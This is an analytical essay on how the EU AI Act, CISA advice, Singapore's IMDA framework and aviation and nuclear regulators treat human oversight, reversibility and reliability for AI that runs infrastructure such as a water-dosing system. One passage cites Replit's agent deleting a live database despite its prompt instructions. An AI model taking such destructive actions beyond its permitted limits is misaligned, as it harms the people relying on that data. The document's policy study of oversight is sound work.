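The duties for uses on the high-risk list, such as water supply, were due to start in August 2026. According to the National Law Review's July 2026 article *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, the Omnibus moved them to 2 December 2027 and moved the duties for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Until December 2027, the water company has no duty under these parts of the Act to supervise its dosing AI, though other laws on drinking water still apply.

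### How the Act treats reversibility

Under Article 7, the European Commission must consider certain criteria before it adds a use to the high-risk list. One criterion, close to C in the formula for harm, is how autonomously the AI acts and whether a person can override it. Another, close to R, is how easily people can correct or reverse the outcome.

Under the second criterion, the Commission may not consider an outcome easily reversible if it harms health, safety or fundamental rights. A stomach upset that passes in two days and a permanent kidney injury therefore both count as hard to reverse, and only the criterion on the extent of the harm distinguishes them. The rule is crude, but it prevents a company from presenting an injury as reversible because it has offered compensation.

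The wording leaves some doubt about whether draining the tank at the waterworks reverses the "outcome". It does if the outcome is the bad dose, but not if it is illness. Reading "outcome" as the dose makes more sense for a drained batch, since nobody has drunk the water and so nobody's health has been harmed.

These criteria govern the Commission's list, not the design of a particular plant. Two waterworks fall under the same heading even if one has a tank that holds water for six hours and the other sends it straight to people's homes. The Act doesn't specify how much more reliable the second plant's AI must be.

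Reversibility also affects which failures developers have to report as serious incidents. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. If a faulty AI cuts off a town's water for a day and engineers then restore it, the disruption may not qualify unless it also causes one of the other harms. A bad dose that the staff drain in time wouldn't qualify either. This limits the reporting burden, but regulators may hear little about near misses, which could show whether operators and drains are as effective as designers assume.

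### Oversight without a final say

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. They must be able to understand its limits, notice when it behaves oddly, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. They must also be able to interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure that leaves it in a safe state. When interrupted, the dosing AI would have to hand over to the simple backup rule, because stopping the chlorine would be dangerous.

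None of this normally requires a person to approve each action, so the waterworks can let its AI act under supervision. But for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the Act requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule does not apply in policing, migration, border control or asylum where the law considers it disproportionate.

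The Act requires oversight to be commensurate with the AI's risks, autonomy and context. This is the closest the Act comes to linking controllability with required reliability. A riskier or more autonomous AI needs better oversight, but the Act doesn't require an AI to fail less often if people cannot oversee it well.

Developers also have to remove risks through design first, as far as technically feasible, then control the risks that remain, and provide information and, where appropriate, training. Under this order, a company shouldn't rely on a warning in the manual if it could feasibly fit a dose limiter.

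After the sale, an organisation that uses high-risk AI has its own duties under Article 26 of the EU AI Act. It must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the AI and suspend its use if it may present a serious risk. The water company therefore shares responsibility with the operator.

### A threshold that the developer chooses

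Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, which the developer must state in the instructions. This figure can be a poor guide to safety. If the dosing AI's only mistakes were its ten or so dangerous doses a year, its developer could truthfully state an accuracy of 99.97%.

Article 9 is more useful because it requires developers to test the AI against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Any remaining risk must also be acceptable. An engineer could meet these requirements by using the required reliability from the earlier formula as the threshold.

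But the Act doesn't prescribe this calculation or a level of confidence. A developer might instead choose a threshold of one dangerous dose in 1,000 decisions and test the system on 3,000 simulated decisions, about a month of dosing, without a failure. That threshold would still allow 35 dangerous doses a year. A regulator could object that it doesn't suit a waterworks, but would have to argue from the plant's own risks, because the Act contains no figure to compare it with.

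The rules on robustness are similarly open-ended. High-risk AI must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which developers may achieve with backups or fail-safe plans. Developers must also address the risk that an AI that keeps learning will train on its own faulty outputs.

An update counts as a substantial modification if the developer didn't plan for it in the original assessment and it either affects compliance or changes the AI's purpose. Developers can exempt some changes by describing them in advance. This makes sense for paperwork, but developers usually have to collect the reliability evidence again even after a planned retraining.

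### Advice for plants and utilities

The advice from CISA and its partners covers operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and run physical equipment. The agencies address machine-learning components in general but warn particularly about large language models, which generate text and power most current AI agents. They state that these models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants that use operational technology, because the models may be unreliable and can invent plausible but false information.

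The agencies are less strict about other learned components. They note that some modern controllers already run small predictive models for tasks such as balancing loads or keeping equipment in a known safe state. They generally advise limiting active control by AI unless a person is in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where an AI updates the control logic, they recommend using safety thresholds, readings from other sensors or changes of state to prompt a person to intervene.

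At the waterworks, this advice would favour approval over supervision, at least for unusual doses. It would still need adapting for the storm, when the AI's error is to leave the dose unchanged. That error would trigger a threshold on the chlorine left in the treated water, but not one on changes to the dose.

The agencies also want every process that uses AI to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control. Owners should decide in advance how badly the AI may perform before this happens. Their safety procedures should cover the AI's possible failures and how to bypass or replace it. The agencies warn that operators may lose the manual skills they need to use this fallback.

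It also suggests training staff to check the AI's output against other sensors and their own senses, which would help if mud covered the waterworks' shared sensor.

A fictional example in the guidance shows how easily owners can measure the wrong thing. A company wants an AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead. Its targets are 25% less downtime, 15% lower maintenance costs and a 10% improvement in the equipment's overall effectiveness. The company identifies the risk that staff might replace equipment too early. A generator failing without warning is more dangerous, but the example covers this only indirectly, through a requirement for reliable failure detection with no numerical target.

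The guidance is expressly voluntary, so a water company could ignore all of it without breaking the law, unless another rule or a contract required the same thing. Its statement that "humans are responsible for functional safety" doesn't make an operator or a manager liable, although elsewhere the agencies tell owners to define everyone's role before an accident happens.

### Singapore's approach to reversible actions

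Singapore's framework gives reversibility a larger practical role. IMDA listed it as a risk factor in the first version, in January 2026, and kept it in the May revision. For instance, an agent can easily move an internal meeting it has booked, but it can't take back an email it has sent to someone outside the organization. An action may also be hard to reverse because it creates an obligation, such as a contract.

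The framework recommends that a person approve actions such as permanent deletions, payments and external messages before an agent takes them. It recommends the same for high-stakes actions and unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as normal. Organisations should enforce these limits in the software around an agent where they can, because the agent may not follow instructions in its prompt, as happened when Replit's agent deleted a live database.

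One company in the framework, Dayos, uses an agent to handle its own requests for computer support. Before introducing it, the company scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether staff could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step:

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act without an engineer, with later audits |
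| 30% | Corrections to accounts or connections between systems | Diagnose the problem, but wait for an engineer's approval |
| 10% | Security changes, updates to live systems | Nothing |

This is a clear example of autonomy that depends on both controllability and reversibility. The access requests in the first row may be less reversible than Dayos claims, since it describes them as fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access within seconds, but if the agent gives the wrong person access to confidential files, that person may copy them before the next audit, and withdrawing access would not undo the leak.

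The May revision added ways to check that human approval still works. Organisations can track how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how quickly they respond. A very low rejection rate may mean that people are approving everything automatically.

A low rejection rate may also mean that the agent is very good. If the waterworks operator had to approve every dose, a perfect operator would reject only the ten dangerous ones a year, about 0.03% of the total. An operator who noticed only half of them would reject about 0.014%. Both rates are tiny, and the plant's records wouldn't show how many dangerous doses he missed until somebody found the bad water. Staged failures, like the dangerous commands Anthropic hid among its testers' requests, are a much more direct way to measure the share of dangerous actions a reviewer catches.

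IMDA also advises that systems deny an action by default when nobody is available to approve it. This is right for deleting a database, which can usually wait for approval. For the dosing AI in a storm, denying a new dose would leave the old, dangerous one running. Doing nothing isn't safe for every system, so the default has to be whichever action is safe without supervision.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A company would commit no offence merely by ignoring the framework, but it could still have to answer for records its agent deleted.

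### Aviation and nuclear power

EASA's 2024 concept paper on machine learning divides AI into three levels, each with two sublevels. At Level 1, the AI gives a person information or supports a decision. At Level 2, the person and the AI work as a team. The person keeps full authority at Level 2A and shares some of it with the AI at Level 2B. At Level 3A, the AI acts by itself and a person has limited authority, mainly after an alert. At Level 3B, nobody supervises the AI.

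These levels describe how the operator supervises the AI, not just whether there is an override button. Suppose the waterworks operator watches the doses during the day but only responds to alarms at night. The arrangement is then roughly Level 2B by day and Level 3A by night, even though the AI is the same. If the company's evidence about the operator comes only from day shifts, it doesn't support the night-time arrangement.

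In November 2025, EASA followed this with its first proposed rules on AI trustworthiness in aviation, which are meant to connect aviation law with the AI Act's requirements. They cover Levels 1 and 2 but not Level 3, where people would have the least control. Aircraft makers must still meet the ordinary certification rules, including the one-in-a-billion limit on catastrophic failures. That limit applies to the aircraft's systems and not specifically to the AI.

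The nuclear regulators' paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, considers an AI's autonomy together with the consequences of its failure. An AI that helps staff search old maintenance reports would need less scrutiny than one that operated safety equipment on its own. Considering both factors is better than considering autonomy alone, because a fully autonomous AI that schedules the canteen would not endanger the reactor. An AI that only advises engineers could be dangerous if they rely on it to decide which pipe to inspect.

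The formula uses autonomy as a rough guide to how little people control a failure, and the consequences help to determine the tolerable rate of harm. Reversibility enters only through the consequences. The paper offers principles rather than new requirements, so most of a plant's requirements still come from its existing licence and safety rules.

### Are oversight duties too vague to enforce?

Critics have a strong case against duties like those in Article 14. Suppose two waterworks have the same AI, training course, screens and override button. The operator at one catches 90% of bad doses, while the operator at the other, who works alone at night, catches 30% and so misses seven times as many. A regulator who checks only the documents would have no reason to treat the two arrangements differently.

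Some of the duties also require the wrong evidence. The Act requires developers to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, but awareness may not be enough, since explicit instructions didn't prevent the crashes in Volvo's experiments.

Enforcement is harder still because the Act lets developers assess most of the uses on its high-risk list, including AI in the water supply, without an outside body.

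Defenders of the Act reply that a general law is not meant to supply all the details. A dosing AI and an exam-marking AI need different kinds of oversight, and any single figure would be too strict for one or too lenient for the other. European standards bodies are writing technical standards to supply these details, and an AI is presumed to comply if its developer follows an officially recognised standard. Delays to these standards were one reason for postponing the high-risk duties.

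Sector rules can be much more specific. Japan's plant-safety guideline prohibits giving a learned component a safety function of SIL 2 or higher, and British nuclear inspectors generally don't let designers rely on an operator during the first 30 minutes. Under the amended AI Act, the Commission may limit the Act's overlapping requirements where EU product law already gives equal or better protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify when those limits apply.

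This reply works well for aircraft and nuclear plants, which have experienced regulators and detailed rules, but less well for a small water company. CISA and its partners warned in December 2025 that current international AI standards mainly suit ordinary information technology rather than physical plants, and that AI may not meet the safety standards such plants require. The industrial safety standards also do not establish how often an operator will catch the AI's mistakes.

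*Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) proposes a more specific scheme, with four modes of oversight matched to infrastructure sectors by the complexity of the task, the level of risk and the severity of the consequences. It argues for limiting AI's autonomy because AI built for statistically ordinary uncertainty copes poorly with crises and cascading failures. Such a scheme could give regulators a useful starting point, but they would still need to adjust the mode for each plant, since a waterworks with a six-hour tank gives its operator far more time to respond than one without.

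The duties are probably enforceable in obvious cases, such as an AI with no override or an overseer with no training. They are weakest where a trained person is present but catches too few errors, which the experiments suggest is common. Regulators could address this without a new law, because the Act already obliges developers to demonstrate compliance on request. A regulator could ask what share of errors the design assumes the overseer will catch, and how the developer tested that assumption. The Act doesn't explicitly require a trial with staged failures, but developers would probably need something similar to show that oversight is effective.

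### Acting before dependence sets in

Rules can also come too late. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) argue in *Load-Bearing*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that AI is spreading through American infrastructure faster than owners can protect those systems. They expect AI to gradually replace workers, leaving fewer people who can intervene during a failure or take over the work again afterwards. Correcting mistakes could then become prohibitively expensive.

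Pendleton and colleagues' main historical comparison is with the internet. American utilities began connecting their systems to it in the 1990s and have struggled with cyberattacks ever since. The researchers also point to large outages at cloud companies, which confirmed a warning in their earlier study about concentrating essential services in a few firms. With AI, the dependence is mutual, because data centres need electricity, water and communications, and the companies that supply these increasingly use AI. A power cut could therefore disable an AI that engineers need to restore the power.

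They recommend acting now to apply established methods for making new technology resilient, while companies are spending heavily on AI and can include the cost in what they build. Their proposals are for federal and state governments, businesses and non-governmental bodies.

A company might not do this by itself, as some invented figures show. Suppose the waterworks can keep its old dosing program and a trained crew for 100,000 a year, or 1 million over ten years. If it gives them up and the AI then proves faulty, replacing them will cost 3 million and take two years. Counting only its own costs, the company saves money by keeping them only if the chance of needing them is above one in three. But if two more years with the faulty AI would also do 17 million of harm to the town, keeping them is worthwhile at any chance above one in 20. If the chance is between one in 20 and one in three, the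 company saves money by giving them up, and the town bears the risk.

The history of the internet shows that adding protection later is expensive. It is weaker evidence about which rules to make, because it doesn't show that regulators in the 1990s would have known what to require. Detailed rules for today's AI could soon be out of date or could hold back safer designs. A duty to keep a working alternative is less likely to have these problems, because a plant can practise running without its AI whatever kind of AI it uses.

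Postponing a law can increase dependence on the AI it regulates. As enacted in 2024, the AI Act largely exempts high-risk systems already on the market when its requirements take effect, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by a later deadline. If the exemption's cutoff moves with the new dates, private infrastructure companies have gained 16 months to install AI that may never have to meet the Act's oversight requirements.
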